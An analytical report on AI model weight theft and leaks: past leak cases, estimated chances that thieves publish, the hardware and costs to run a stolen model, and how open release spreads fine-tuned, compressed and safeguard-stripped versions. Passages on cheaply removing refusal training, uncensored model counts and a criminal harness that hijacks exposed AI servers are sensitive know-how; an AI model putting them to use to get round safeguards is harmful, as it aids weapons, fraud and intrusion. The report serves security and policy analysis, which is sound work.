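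RAND counted one, or arguably two, irreversible leaks, citing press reports on LLaMA and Miqu. It does not say which of the two it considers arguable. Neither leak is known to have involved a break-in at the developer, and neither model came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

The highest-ranked leaked model was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta was about to release openly. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* places it third among the 67 models that Epoch tracked at its release on 23 July 2024. Copies of the base version reportedly appeared on 4chan and Hugging Face one day earlier.

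Meta also gave OPT-175B to approved researchers in 2022, but the weights had not leaked publicly by the 2023 deadline of the Metaculus question about a leak. However, OPT-175B was weak for its size, so few people had much reason to want it.

No comparable leak of a leading model's weights appears to have become public in 2025 or 2026. The users described in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gained access to a running model and are not known to have taken any weights, despite the word "leaked" in the headline.

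### Source code, by who took it

Source code has leaked far more often than model weights and has a longer record of leaks. What happened to the code afterward depended largely on who took it.

Restricted code sometimes becomes public without being stolen. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, according to OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Futurism's *Agent Leak* reports that a company spokesperson blamed human error in packaging a release. A file that Anthropic had shared contained a link to the code that anyone could follow. The leak did not include Claude's weights.

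Anthropic then used a copyright request to remove more than 8,000 copies and adaptations from GitHub, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. One programmer had already used AI tools to rewrite the code in other programming languages, which kept it available. The speed of the copying suggests that a developer has hours at most to undo such a mistake.

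Extortionists usually try to sell first and threaten to publish if nobody pays. In February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data from the chipmaker Nvidia. It demanded changes to Nvidia's graphics cards and software, then published around 20 gigabytes, including source code. In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP offered about 450 of Mistral's internal repositories for roughly $25,000 and threatened to leak them if it found no buyer, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The files included code for training models and delivering them to customers. Mistral said its core systems and user data were unaffected.

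A month later, Lapsus$ made the same threat about 3,800 internal GitHub repositories, including the source code of GitHub's AI assistant Copilot, according to Daily Security Review's *Lapsus$ Lists GitHub Internal Repos for Sale, Copilot Source Included*. It is unclear whether either group carried out its threat. But SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracked TeamPCP's attacks in 2026, recorded that data from the drug company AstraZeneca was released during the same campaign, so at least one such threat was carried out.

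An extortionist who held a model's weights could publish a sample to prove it without giving the public a working model, because a small part of a model will usually not run. A thief of source code lacks this option, since twenty gigabytes of a company's code can be useful to a reader even if the rest is missing.

Activists take files to expose them. In 2015 a hacker known as Phineas Fisher published about 400 gigabytes from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spying software to governments. Within days, criminals were using one of the company's attacks on the Flash video player. The person who posted Twitch's source code on 4chan in October 2021 also gave an activist motive, writing that the streaming site's users were toxic and that it needed more competition.

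*Insiders* vary much more in what they do. In January 2023, someone posted about 45 gigabytes of code from the Russian technology company Yandex on a hacking forum. Yandex denied being hacked, and press reports pointed to a former employee. In 2017, WikiLeaks published files on the CIA's hacking tools, and a jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of taking the files. Linwei Ding, by contrast, wanted Google's secrets for his own company, and publishing them would have helped his competitors.

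States have mostly kept what they stole private. Google announced in January 2010 that attackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property the month before, and nobody is known to have published it. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service used tampered updates from the software company SolarWinds to enter many American networks, including Microsoft's, where it downloaded parts of the source code for cloud and email products. A few weeks later, a website offered supposed Microsoft code from the intrusion for $600,000, but nobody confirmed that the seller had it.

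Some cases fit none of these groups. The source code of Windows XP appeared on 4chan in September 2020, 19 years after Microsoft released the system. The person who posted it claimed to have assembled it from files that hackers had traded privately for years. In 2022 an unknown intruder copied the source code of Okta, which manages logins for other businesses. Tech Newsday's *Okta reports stolen source code* quotes the company as saying that its security does not depend on keeping the code secret. The thief would have gained little by publishing the code, and it does not seem to have become public.

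### The Shadow Brokers

The best precedent for a closely guarded state secret becoming public involves the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts communications and breaks into foreign computers. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some hacking tools that researchers linked to the NSA and tried to auction the rest. One of the published tools, EXTRABACON, attacked Cisco firewalls. De Tomas Colatin notes in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)* that others modified it to work against newer versions of Cisco's software.

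The auction attracted little money. In January 2017 the group published screenshots of a collection of Windows tools from 2013, including EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files. Russo infers that the screenshots warned the tools' owners that the whole collection could become public at any time. Microsoft cancelled its regular February security update and fixed the flaw in March. The NSA had reportedly used EternalBlue for five years. The agency told Microsoft, but not the public, about the theft, according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*.

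The Shadow Brokers gave political reasons for some of what they did next. In an April post, they objected to an American attack on a Syrian airfield that Russian forces also used (summarised in the encyclopedia article *The Shadow Brokers*). On 14 April, they published EternalBlue and many other tools. That night, Roberts (2017) updated *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks* with Microsoft's assurance that it had already patched the flaws.

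Many organisations had not installed the patch. On 12 May, 28 days after the publication, a program called WannaCry began spreading between unpatched computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. Fortune (2017) reported that WannaCry's makers had built the leaked tools into it.

Criminals also repurposed other tools from the collection and sold them on underground forums, according to a Fortune report (2017), although these seemed less damaging. In that report, Derek Manky, a strategist at the security company Fortinet, called WannaCry probably the "high-water mark" for the leaked tools. Six weeks later, an attack called NotPetya, which also used EternalBlue, did even more damage.

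The United States later blamed WannaCry on North Korea and NotPetya on Russia's military, so the two most destructive uses of the leaked tools probably came from other states. The evidence that ordinary criminals benefited comes mainly from the smaller attacks and the forum sales. The case is therefore good evidence that a leaked secret can spread to many kinds of actor, including states that could not easily have built the tools themselves, but weaker evidence that criminals could use it to cause a catastrophe.

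Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools. Many researchers suspected Russia. Investigators also examined whether an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on an outside computer. The case could therefore be classed under states, insiders or extortionists.

EternalBlue differs from a model's weights in three ways. It was a small program that ran on any computer, while a large model needs expensive hardware. Microsoft could protect its customers from EternalBlue with a patch, but a developer can't patch the copies of its model that other people hold. The collection of tools dated from 2013, but they were still useful because the flaw had remained open until March 2017, whereas a model that took four years to reach the public would be far behind the open models available by then.

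### Whether a skilled thief would publish

People who discuss AI security online sometimes dismiss the risk of a public leak. They argue that only a sophisticated hacker could steal weights from a company like OpenAI, and that no such hacker would go to that trouble just to post them on 4chan.

The argument works well for a spy agency that wants to use the model. Publishing the weights would reveal the theft to the developer, might expose the agency's methods, and would give the model to the agency's rivals. A criminal who hopes to sell the weights also has a reason to keep them secret, since a buyer will pay little for a file anyone can download.

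The incentive to keep stolen weights secret is much weaker for people who have other aims. An extortionist must sometimes publish, because victims would otherwise stop believing the threats. A thief may also want to hurt the developer. In one online discussion, a participant thought it plausible that leaks would substantially cut AI companies' profits, and that this could do more good than keeping the weights in few hands. An activist who agreed would have a reason to post the weights. States can also publish stolen material to hurt a target, as Russia's military intelligence service did in 2016 when it stole and released Democratic Party emails. A government that was losing the AI race might decide that ruining a competitor's business was worth more than a private copy of its model.

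Nor does every leak need a sophisticated hacker. Whoever leaked Miqu already had the files, and the same is probably true of LLaMA.

Thieves also have less reason for secrecy as what they stole loses value. People who had traded Windows XP code privately lost little when it became public in 2020, because Microsoft had stopped supporting the system six years earlier. The Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue only after Microsoft had patched the flaw it exploited. A thief who guards a leading model may become careless with it two years later, when open models are better and publication matters much less.

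### Why there is no clean base rate

The next table sorts the cases by who took the code or model. It leaves out Claude Code, which nobody took, and Llama 3.1, which Meta released a day after it leaked.

| Taker | Became public | Apparently stayed private | Outcome unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised recipient | LLaMA (probably), Miqu | | |
| Activist | Hacking Team, Twitch | | |
| Extortionist | Nvidia (in part) | | Mistral and GitHub (2026) |
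| Insider | Yandex (probably), CIA tools | Google (Ding) | |
| State | | Google (2009), Microsoft (2020) | |
| Unknown or disputed | NovelAI, Windows XP, NSA tools | OpenAI (2023), Okta | |

The code or model became public in ten of the fifteen cases with a known outcome, or 67 per cent. This almost certainly far overstates how often thieves publish what they steal, because published leaks are visible to everyone, while other thefts are counted only if the victim discovers them and someone discloses them. Google said in 2010 that the attackers who broke into its systems had also targeted at least twenty other large companies, but only a few of those companies, including Adobe, publicly confirmed it.

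The estimated share of thefts in which the stolen material became public depends heavily on how many quiet thefts become known. If all published thefts become known but only one quiet theft in four does, the five known quiet cases stand for 20, and the share falls to 10 out of 30, or 33 per cent. If one quiet theft in ten becomes known, the share is 10 out of 60, or 17 per cent. If one in fifty does, it is 4 per cent. Nobody knows which of these rates is closest to the truth, and the fifteen cases are famous ones rather than a random sample.

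A single publication rate would also combine thieves with opposite aims. Activists nearly always publish what they steal and spies hardly ever do, so the overall rate depends on how many of each are counted. For predicting whether a stolen closed model would become public, the mix of likely thieves matters more than the average over past cases.

### A range for each type of taker

The publication rates in the next table are judgements based on these cases and on each thief's motive. Each rate is the probability that a working copy is published within a year of the theft. The theft rates are invented to show how the probabilities of theft and publication combine for one closed laboratory.

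| Taker | Chance of theft per year (invented) | Chance that the thief publishes | Chance of a public leak per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | 20% | 1–10% | 0.2–2% |
| Insider | 2% | 10–50% | 0.2–1% |
| Extortionist | 2% | 30–80% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Activist | 0.5% | 80–95% | 0.4–0.5% |
| Total | about 24% | | about 1–5% |

The range for states is based more on motive than on counting cases. Two thefts with no publication would be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a publication rate as high as 78 per cent. A better reason for a low figure is that governments have stolen industrial and military secrets for decades and have usually kept them for their own use. The upper end allows for a government that publishes to damage the developer.

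The range for extortionists is wide because a victim or a private buyer may pay to keep the material from being published, and because a group may publish only a sample. The range for insiders depends on how many keep what they take private, as Ding did, and how many leak it for publication, as Schulte did.

The table leaves out authorised recipients because a developer that keeps its weights closed shares them with few outsiders, mainly the cloud companies that run its models. If a developer shares files with hundreds of researchers or customers, the chance of a public leak within a year might be 30 to 80 per cent. LLaMA and Miqu support the upper part of that range, and OPT-175B the lower part.

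In the example, someone steals the weights in about one year in four, but they become public in at most about one year in twenty. The chance of a public leak over four months, the average lead over open models, is between 0.5 and 1.7 per cent. States commit about four fifths of the thefts but cause only 14 per cent of the leaks at the low end of the ranges and 39 per cent at the high end. Insiders, criminals and activists cause the rest, and RAND's SL3 is largely meant to stop them. A laboratory that could not keep out a determined state could therefore still prevent many of the thefts that would make its model public.

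The figure for states may be too low over longer periods, because an agency that steals weights then has to protect them. The Shadow Brokers may have got their tools by breaking into the NSA, one of the most secretive organisations in the world. Each state that holds a stolen copy gives insiders and other thieves another place to steal it from, and the original developer cannot secure that place.

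## What a thief needs to use a stolen model

A thief who steals a model's weights, and perhaps some files stored near them, has the most expensive part of an AI system but still has to assemble the rest. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, made the same point about downloaded weights in April 2026, when people feared an open model as capable as Claude Mythos. His article *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, lists three things behind such a system: the weights, the tools through which the model acts, and the computing power and software to run it. He concludes that far fewer people could run the model than could download it.

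| What the thief needs | Does it come with the weights? | Other ways to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and settings | Mostly | Copy the settings file or find the missing values by trial |
| Tokenizer, the table that turns text into numbered tokens | No, but it is a small file | Copy it from the developer |
| Inference software | No | Copy the developer's or adapt an open program |
| Accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic | No | Buy, rent or hijack them |
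| Tools for an agent | No | Copy, adapt or write them |
| Staff | No | Hire or assign them |

### Settings and software

The files reveal much of the architecture, because the sizes of the blocks of numbers show how many layers and experts the network has. The files may not show how many experts the network uses for each token. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, uses 8 of its 384 experts plus one that is always active. A thief who did not know this number would have to find the setting or test different values.

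Each new architecture also needs software that supports it. Before Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights, the hosting company Northflank listed what customers would need besides the weights and the licence: settings and tokenizer files, instructions, and a version of the open-source program vLLM that could handle K3's new attention design. Some people who downloaded the earlier Kimi K2.5 got an error because their software did not support its architecture.

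Smaller pieces of the software matter too. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide for users of a Bulgarian supercomputer, includes settings for interpreting the model's requests to use tools and for separating its reasoning from its final answer. When Kimi K2 Thinking came out, only unfinished test versions of the software had such features, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide*.

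Moonshot and outside programmers solved these problems for everyone. A thief with a closed model cannot ask for public help without risking exposure. But the servers where the developer runs the model also hold the software and settings it needs, so an intruder who reaches the weights there may be able to copy all three at once.

Developers may eventually be able to make stolen weights useless on unapproved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes such a proposal from the company OPAQUE. Its public demonstration used synthetic evidence of approved hardware instead of real chips, so it does not yet show that the lock would stop a thief.

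### Hardware for one copy

For a model with one trillion parameters, the weights alone take up:

1 trillion × 1 byte (8 bits) = 1,000 gigabytes

1 trillion × 0.5 bytes (4 bits) = 500 gigabytes

Real files are somewhat larger than the second figure. Discoverer puts the 4-bit version of Kimi K2.6, which has one trillion parameters, at about 594 gigabytes on disk and 640 gigabytes in the accelerators' memory.

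A server also needs memory for the cache, where it stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation to avoid recomputing them. An Nvidia H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the newer B200 has 180, according to the cloud company AceCloud. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes. The 4-bit model leaves almost 490 gigabytes free, but the 8-bit model would leave only 128, which is probably why vLLM's *Kimi-K2-Instruct* recommends 16 H200s for an 8-bit model of this size.

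Nvidia's *Kimi-K2.6* describes two tested setups for the 4-bit model, using either eight H200s or four B200s per copy. The costs below use the median on-demand prices for November 2026 in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), which are $4.61 an hour for an H200 and $7.99 for a B200.

| Format | Accelerators for one copy | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 16 H200s | $1,770 |
| 4 bits | 8 H200s | $885 |
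| 4 bits | 4 B200s | $767 |

Leading closed models may be much larger. Lambert guesses that Mythos has about 8 trillion parameters and would need roughly 100 H100s, an older Nvidia chip, renting for about $10,000 a day in total. He warns against treating these figures as fact, but the rent is consistent with Sarı's November price of $3.92 an hour per H100, which gives $9,408 a day for 100. One published configuration for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses 32 H200s.

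Lambert's estimate supports his view that such a model would not give every teenager a superweapon. The $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for an amateur attacker would pay for about two and a half hours of use. The $1 million it assumes for a crime syndicate would pay for 106 days, if the syndicate could spend that much again after the theft. The cost is therefore a much greater obstacle for amateurs than for organised criminals.

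Renting servers is risky for a thief, because the cloud company may know who is paying and could discover the files. Newer hardware will make it easier to run a stolen model on a server in a private room. An eight-accelerator server from Nvidia's Rubin generation has 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the 8-bit weights of two models with a trillion parameters each.

### One answer or ten thousand agents

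Suppose someone wants a single 10,000-token set of instructions for making a weapon. At about 50 tokens a second, the speed Nvidia aimed for in its tests, the model would write it in 200 seconds. Eight H200s cost $37 an hour, so even if setting up the model took several days, the computing would cost only a few thousand dollars.

Some harmful campaigns need still less. *Small models, big threats* (2026) found that the campaigns it studied took relatively modest computing power, and warned that rules aimed at large models may miss small ones. It defines small models as those with fewer than 30 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model take up 15 gigabytes and fit on one good gaming graphics card.

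A state that wants ten thousand AI agents working at once needs far more. If each agent had its own copy of the 4-bit trillion-parameter model, the total would be:

10,000 copies × 4 B200s = 40,000 B200s

Most agents do not need their own copy of the model, because a server can use the same weights for several conversations at once. In Nvidia's test, four copies on 16 B200s ran 64 agent sessions, or 16 per copy. On 32 H200s, four copies ran 48 sessions, or 12 per copy.

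| Ten thousand agents | B200s | Rent per day | H200s | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy each | 40,000 | $7.7 million | 80,000 | $8.9 million |
| Shared copies | 2,500 | $480,000 | 6,700 | $740,000 |

The shared figures assume that the agents resemble those in Nvidia's test. Their typical input was 64,000 tokens, and the server could reuse earlier processing for about 90 per cent of it. Agents that constantly read new material would need more hardware.

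Nvidia plans the same number of Rubin accelerators, 40,000, for a 100-megawatt data centre. Even the 2,500 B200s might be hard to rent quickly. In early November, Sarı could confirm that B200s were available in only 15 per cent of listings, although the status of many others was unknown. A country under export controls would find the chips even harder to get.

Agents need a lot of computing power partly because they process long inputs. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports about 2,250 output tokens per second per accelerator for short requests served on 128 H200s. In Nvidia's test of agents on H200s, the rate was 66.5 tokens per second per accelerator. The two tests used different formats and settings, so the agents' long inputs explain only part of the difference.

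### Tools and people

An agent needs a harness, a program that passes it information, carries out its commands and returns the results. Lambert suspects that Mythos's harness had its own improvements. A stolen model may do worse with a harness it was not trained to use.

The harness can also leak separately from the weights. Newport notes in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that Claude Code's source leaked accidentally a week before Anthropic announced Mythos. Someone who later stole the weights could have started from that code.

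Criminals can write harnesses too. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes one that the security company Symantec captured with a decoy server. It gives a model about 74 tools, including ones for scanning the internet and emptying databases. The operators look for other people's unprotected AI servers and use the models there to plan and carry out break-ins, so the servers' owners pay for the computing.

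These criminals do not have to steal weights, because they use whatever model the victim is running. Their method would work poorly for a stolen model, because the thief would have to find a server with enough memory, copy hundreds of gigabytes to it and hope that the owner did not notice. Symantec obtained the operators' full instructions because the operators sent them to its decoy.

One experienced administrator may be enough to run a single copy of a model that has good published instructions. Discoverer's guide gives each command, from installing the software to tuning it. Large systems take more people. Two groups of specialists worked on the LMSYS deployment, and Moonshot's own staff helped tune the model. An intelligence agency that stole a model could hire similar engineers, but it could not get help from the developer.

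### What a thief might do with the model

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a list of motives he says he wrote hastily, Dave Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because a state such as Russia could not match OpenAI's prices. An unreleased model might attract customers at first, but he expects the developer would then release its best model and undercut the thief.

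He is also sceptical about resale. Another government might pay more than $100 million for the files, but it would have the same trouble running a profitable service or learning how the developer made the model. It could also wait a few months for a similar open model, though waiting is less attractive where open models lag further behind, as they did on AISI's simulated networks. Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, would be interested, which would make the most likely buyers the thief's competitors.

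Studying the weights may not help the thief's researchers much either. Banerjee thinks the weights reveal little about the methods behind the model, unless the developer trained it on internal documents and the thief can get it to repeat them. A reader replied that prompting might not extract such secrets, but that the weights could offer clues to the training data. Banerjee adds that someone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the methods too.

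He raises no such doubts about misuse. With the weights, a thief can retrain the model to stop refusing requests and then use it for weapons development, bioterrorism or mass surveillance. The developer cannot see the thief's requests or cut off access.

Surveillance may need surprisingly little hardware. In the LMSYS test, each H200 assigned to reading input processed about 7,000 tokens a second. At that rate, about 165 H200s could read 1,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million people. The state could easily make a first pass through a large country's texts, though it would need more hardware to write reports or follow up suspicious messages.

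### How a stolen copy ages

The developer keeps improving its model after the theft, and the thief gets none of the updates. Moonshot's open models show how fast this can happen. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.6 in April 2026 and K3 in July 2026. K2.6 has as many parameters as K2, so someone still running K2 would need about as much hardware as someone running the newer K2.6.

A thief can train the stolen model further, but that takes data, researchers and more computing power. A thief with more of these had less need to steal the model.

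A stolen model's age matters most when the thief is competing with others. A company with a year-old model will struggle to sell it, and an army may face an opponent with a better one. But the model can still do everything it could do on the day of the theft. If it can explain how to make a dangerous virus, it will explain it just as well two years later. Its usefulness for hacking falls faster if defenders fix the flaws it can find.

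### A stolen model that speeds up research

Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that the developer already uses for its own AI research. His example is a future GPT-8 that makes research five times faster. A country that was behind could run the stolen copy in its own laboratories, which he thinks would make it dramatically easier to leap ahead.

Suppose the country is 12 months of ordinary work behind when the developer starts using the model. Over the next six months the developer does 30 months' worth of work.

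| | Work the country does in six months | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Without the stolen model | 6 months' worth | 12 + 30 − 6 = 36 months' worth |
| With the stolen model | 30 months' worth | 12 + 30 − 30 = 12 months' worth |

The theft is extremely valuable here, but it only keeps the country from falling further behind. To overtake its rival, the country would need another advantage, such as more computing power or the rival slowing down to improve its security.

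The country may not get the full fivefold increase, since AI experiments need accelerators too. If it had enough hardware to double its research speed, it would do 12 months' worth of work in the six months and finish 30 months behind. Still, it would matter much less than in the commercial case that the copy was ageing, because the country could use the stolen model to build its own successor before the copy became obsolete.

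### Keeping the model or sharing it

A state that shares a stolen model runs some of the same risks as one that publishes it. Banerjee points to the diplomatic damage from exposure and to the tighter security that would probably follow, which might leave the thief with "one chance". He is unsure about the second risk, because security is hard and attackers may get many chances.

A state that stole the weights but was short of accelerators might share them with an ally that has spare data centres. It might also trade them for money or intelligence. To attack another country while denying responsibility, it could give them to a criminal group or another proxy. Every additional holder would make exposure more likely, so the state might wait until the model was older before sharing it.

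The state could run the model on its own servers and let partners send requests, rather than give them the files. It could then monitor what they did and cut them off. But it would have to keep outsiders from reaching the service, and a partner that collected enough answers could use them to train an imitation.

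## What public release gives users that private theft does not

A thief has to build everything around a stolen model without help, while after an open release thousands of strangers do this work in public and share the results. People also adopt new models quickly. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found that five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

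### From published files to a usable model

After a public release, programmers first adapt inference programs such as vLLM to the new network. Users report errors, and someone posts a fix. Once one person has solved a problem, everyone else can follow a guide, such as Discoverer's, instead of solving it again.

Other people make smaller copies, usually by *quantization*, which means storing each weight less precisely. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16. Suppose a small group of weights all lie between −0.8 and 0.7. A program can space 16 values evenly across that range, 0.1 apart, and replace each weight with the nearest one, so 0.3127 becomes 0.3. The rounding errors are small and partly cancel out, so the model's answers usually change little. *Learning From the Best*, a 2026 study of popular Hugging Face models, says such copies may be easier to run and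 share because they are smaller and faster.

Engineers can also remove parts of the network. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes how the chipmaker NVIDIA cut Llama 3.1 405B to 253 billion parameters by removing or narrowing some of the network's blocks. NVIDIA then retrained the smaller model on 153 billion tokens. It scored 88.1 per cent on MMLU, against 88.6 per cent for the original.

The next table shows how much these methods reduce the hardware needed to run Llama 3.1 405B. It counts only the memory for the weights, so a real service would need somewhat more. The prices are based on Sarı's November 2026 figure for an H200.

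| Version | Size of the weights | H200s needed to hold them | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 810 GB | 6 | $664 |
| 8 bits | 405 GB | 3 | $332 |
| 4 bits | 203 GB | 2 | $221 |
| NVIDIA's smaller version at 4 bits | 127 GB | 1 | $111 |

Users often no longer have to wait for the first compressed version of a model. NVIDIA published compressed files along with its 550-billion-parameter model *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and Kimi K3 was released in a 4-bit format.

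People without suitable hardware can use a host, a company that runs open models and charges by the token. *GraphPlanner* (2026) lists two Llama derivatives, with 49 and 51 billion parameters, at $0.90 per million tokens. At that price, a 10,000-token answer would cost less than a cent, while a thief would have to rent or buy a server to get one from a stolen model. But a host can see its customers' requests and block their access, so someone planning a crime may still prefer to run the model privately.

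### Fine-tuned versions and smaller models

*Fine-tuning* means continuing to train a finished model on a small set of chosen examples. It adjusts the weights in the same way as the original training but needs far fewer examples, because the model has already learned the language and most of the facts. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. Fine-tuned versions of large models can appear within weeks of release. The *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a fine-tuned family that includes a version of Llama 3.1 405B, appeared about a month after Meta released the original.

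Hugging Face held about two million models of all kinds by August 2025, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). In the same month, Brooks counted about 300,000 derivatives of Llama and Qwen combined. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracks about 1,500 leading open language models, which had more than 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien et al., 2026) reports over 3 million downloads a month for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone. Download counts greatly exceed the number of users, because automated systems may download the same files repeatedly.

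*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) breaks down Hugging Face downloads by how people made the models. Fine-tuned models account for 21 per cent, models with further general training for 16 per cent and compressed copies for 4 per cent. The last figure probably understates the use of compression, since many people download compressed models elsewhere.

Developers and users also distil smaller models from larger ones. DeepSeek published several such models alongside R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model, in January 2025. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, while R1 solved 79.8 per cent. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama partly on R1's answers. It scored 61.3 per cent on the same competition, up from 10 per cent for the Llama model of that size. Stored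 at 4 bits each, its weights take up about 4 gigabytes and fit on a laptop. A competition score is weak evidence of how much a small model knows in other fields, but this one skill now needs far less hardware.

### Versions without safeguards

Developers usually train an open model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can undo that training. Casper and colleagues think that even if a model resists thousands of steps of retraining, undoing its refusal training might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open model has a version without its refusals.

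10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards. It also counted 8,164 compressed copies of these models, or 2.4 per model. One account's 192 models had about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, while the rest averaged about two. Not counting copies, makers added about 89 models a month before November 2025, and about 338 a month after a new tool made removing safeguards much easier.

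The copies make the models hard to withdraw. One account that had published 936 of them later disappeared from Hugging Face with all its models, but 10a Labs reports that downstream copies remain elsewhere.

The number of versions is a poor measure of danger. An AI model sorted 10a Labs' search results, and nobody checked its accuracy by hand. Several entries may also hold the same weights. The most common models were small, and 41 per cent of all entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. Including merged models and harmful training data, the total was 12,360 entries, well under 1 per cent of the two million models on the site.

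10a Labs also found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use or recommend these models. It classed a quarter of them as openly malicious, such as those that generate malware or help with fraud, and the rest as ambiguous. The number of new programs rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Most of this growth came before the jump in new models, at about the time simpler ways to install them arrived. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that easy installation matters more to users than the number of models available.

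A capable thief can also remove a stolen model's safeguards. The main difference with open release is that people without that skill can download a version someone else has already altered.

### How Llama 3.1 405B became a reasoning model

Published weights can gain capabilities after release, because researchers find better ways to use them. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Two months later, OpenAI launched o1-preview, which does better on hard problems because it was trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. No public method for making such a model existed when Meta released Llama.

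In early 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues published *s1*, along with 1,000 examples they had produced and used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with about 32 billion parameters. Some people who worry about open models claim that anyone can now use these examples to convert Llama 3.1 405B into a reasoning model extremely cheaply, but *s1* did not test them on Llama.

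They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning and answer for each. They then chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 accelerator-hours. At Sarı's price for an H100, that would cost $27, not counting the work of preparing the examples.

The original model solved 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, and after training it solved 15. It reached 17 when the researchers added the word "Wait" each time it tried to stop reasoning, which often led it to find a mistake. Choosing the training examples carefully mattered, since a model trained on 1,000 random ones solved only 11.

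Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned to reason during its original training on trillions of tokens, and that their examples only activated the ability. If so, the ability was in the published weights before anyone knew how to activate it.

The same recipe might work on Llama. If training time rises in proportion to the number of parameters, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B on the 1,000 examples would take about 89 accelerator-hours and cost about $350. But Qwen's original training may have prepared it better for this kind of fine-tuning than Llama's did. The follow-up models listed in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) come in several sizes, but all of them are Qwen models too.

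The known conversions of Llama 3.1 405B took far more work. *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (Teknium, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that used about 5 million examples and 71,616 GPU-hours on B200s. At Sarı's price for a B200, the training would cost about $570,000, less than 1 per cent of the reported cost of GPT-4. It would take about 16 days on the team's 192 B200s.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, NVIDIA measured the original Llama at 69.6 per cent, and Teknium and colleagues measured Hermes 4 with reasoning at 96.2 per cent. Hermes 4 solved 81.9 per cent of the AIME 2024 problems with reasoning on and 11.4 per cent with it off, but the lower score is not a fair measure of the original Llama, because Hermes 4 without reasoning does much worse than the original on MMLU.

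Hermes 4 also refuses fewer requests. On its makers' test of 166 prompts that leading models tend to refuse, it scored 57.1, while the original Llama scored 21.7. A higher score mostly means fewer refusals, although the test rewards refusals in three categories, including the exploitation of minors.

NVIDIA's 253-billion-parameter model was another conversion. One stage of its reasoning training took about 140,000 hours on H100s, which would cost about $550,000 at Sarı's price. In April 2025, nine months after Meta released Llama 3.1, the company Artificial Analysis ranked NVIDIA's model as the most intelligent open one. NVIDIA also found that small sets of examples were not enough for programming, where its models kept improving as the number of examples rose from 25,000 to 736,000. The success of training on 1,000 mostly mathematical examples is therefore weak evidence that someone could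 make an old model good at hacking for a few dollars.

Converting Llama added little to what the public could do, because better open models already existed. By August 2025, an updated DeepSeek R1 scored 86.5 per cent on AIME 2024, above Hermes 4, and was cheaper to run. Later gains would matter more if developers stopped publishing new models. People could for a while keep improving the models they had already downloaded, so a ban on new releases would not freeze what the public can do.

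This also limits how much a developer can learn from testing a model before release. Casper and colleagues use the term "capability overhangs" for abilities that standard tests miss but fine-tuning or longer reasoning can bring out. They know of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it before release by retraining it as a malicious user might. Even that developer could use only the methods available at the time.

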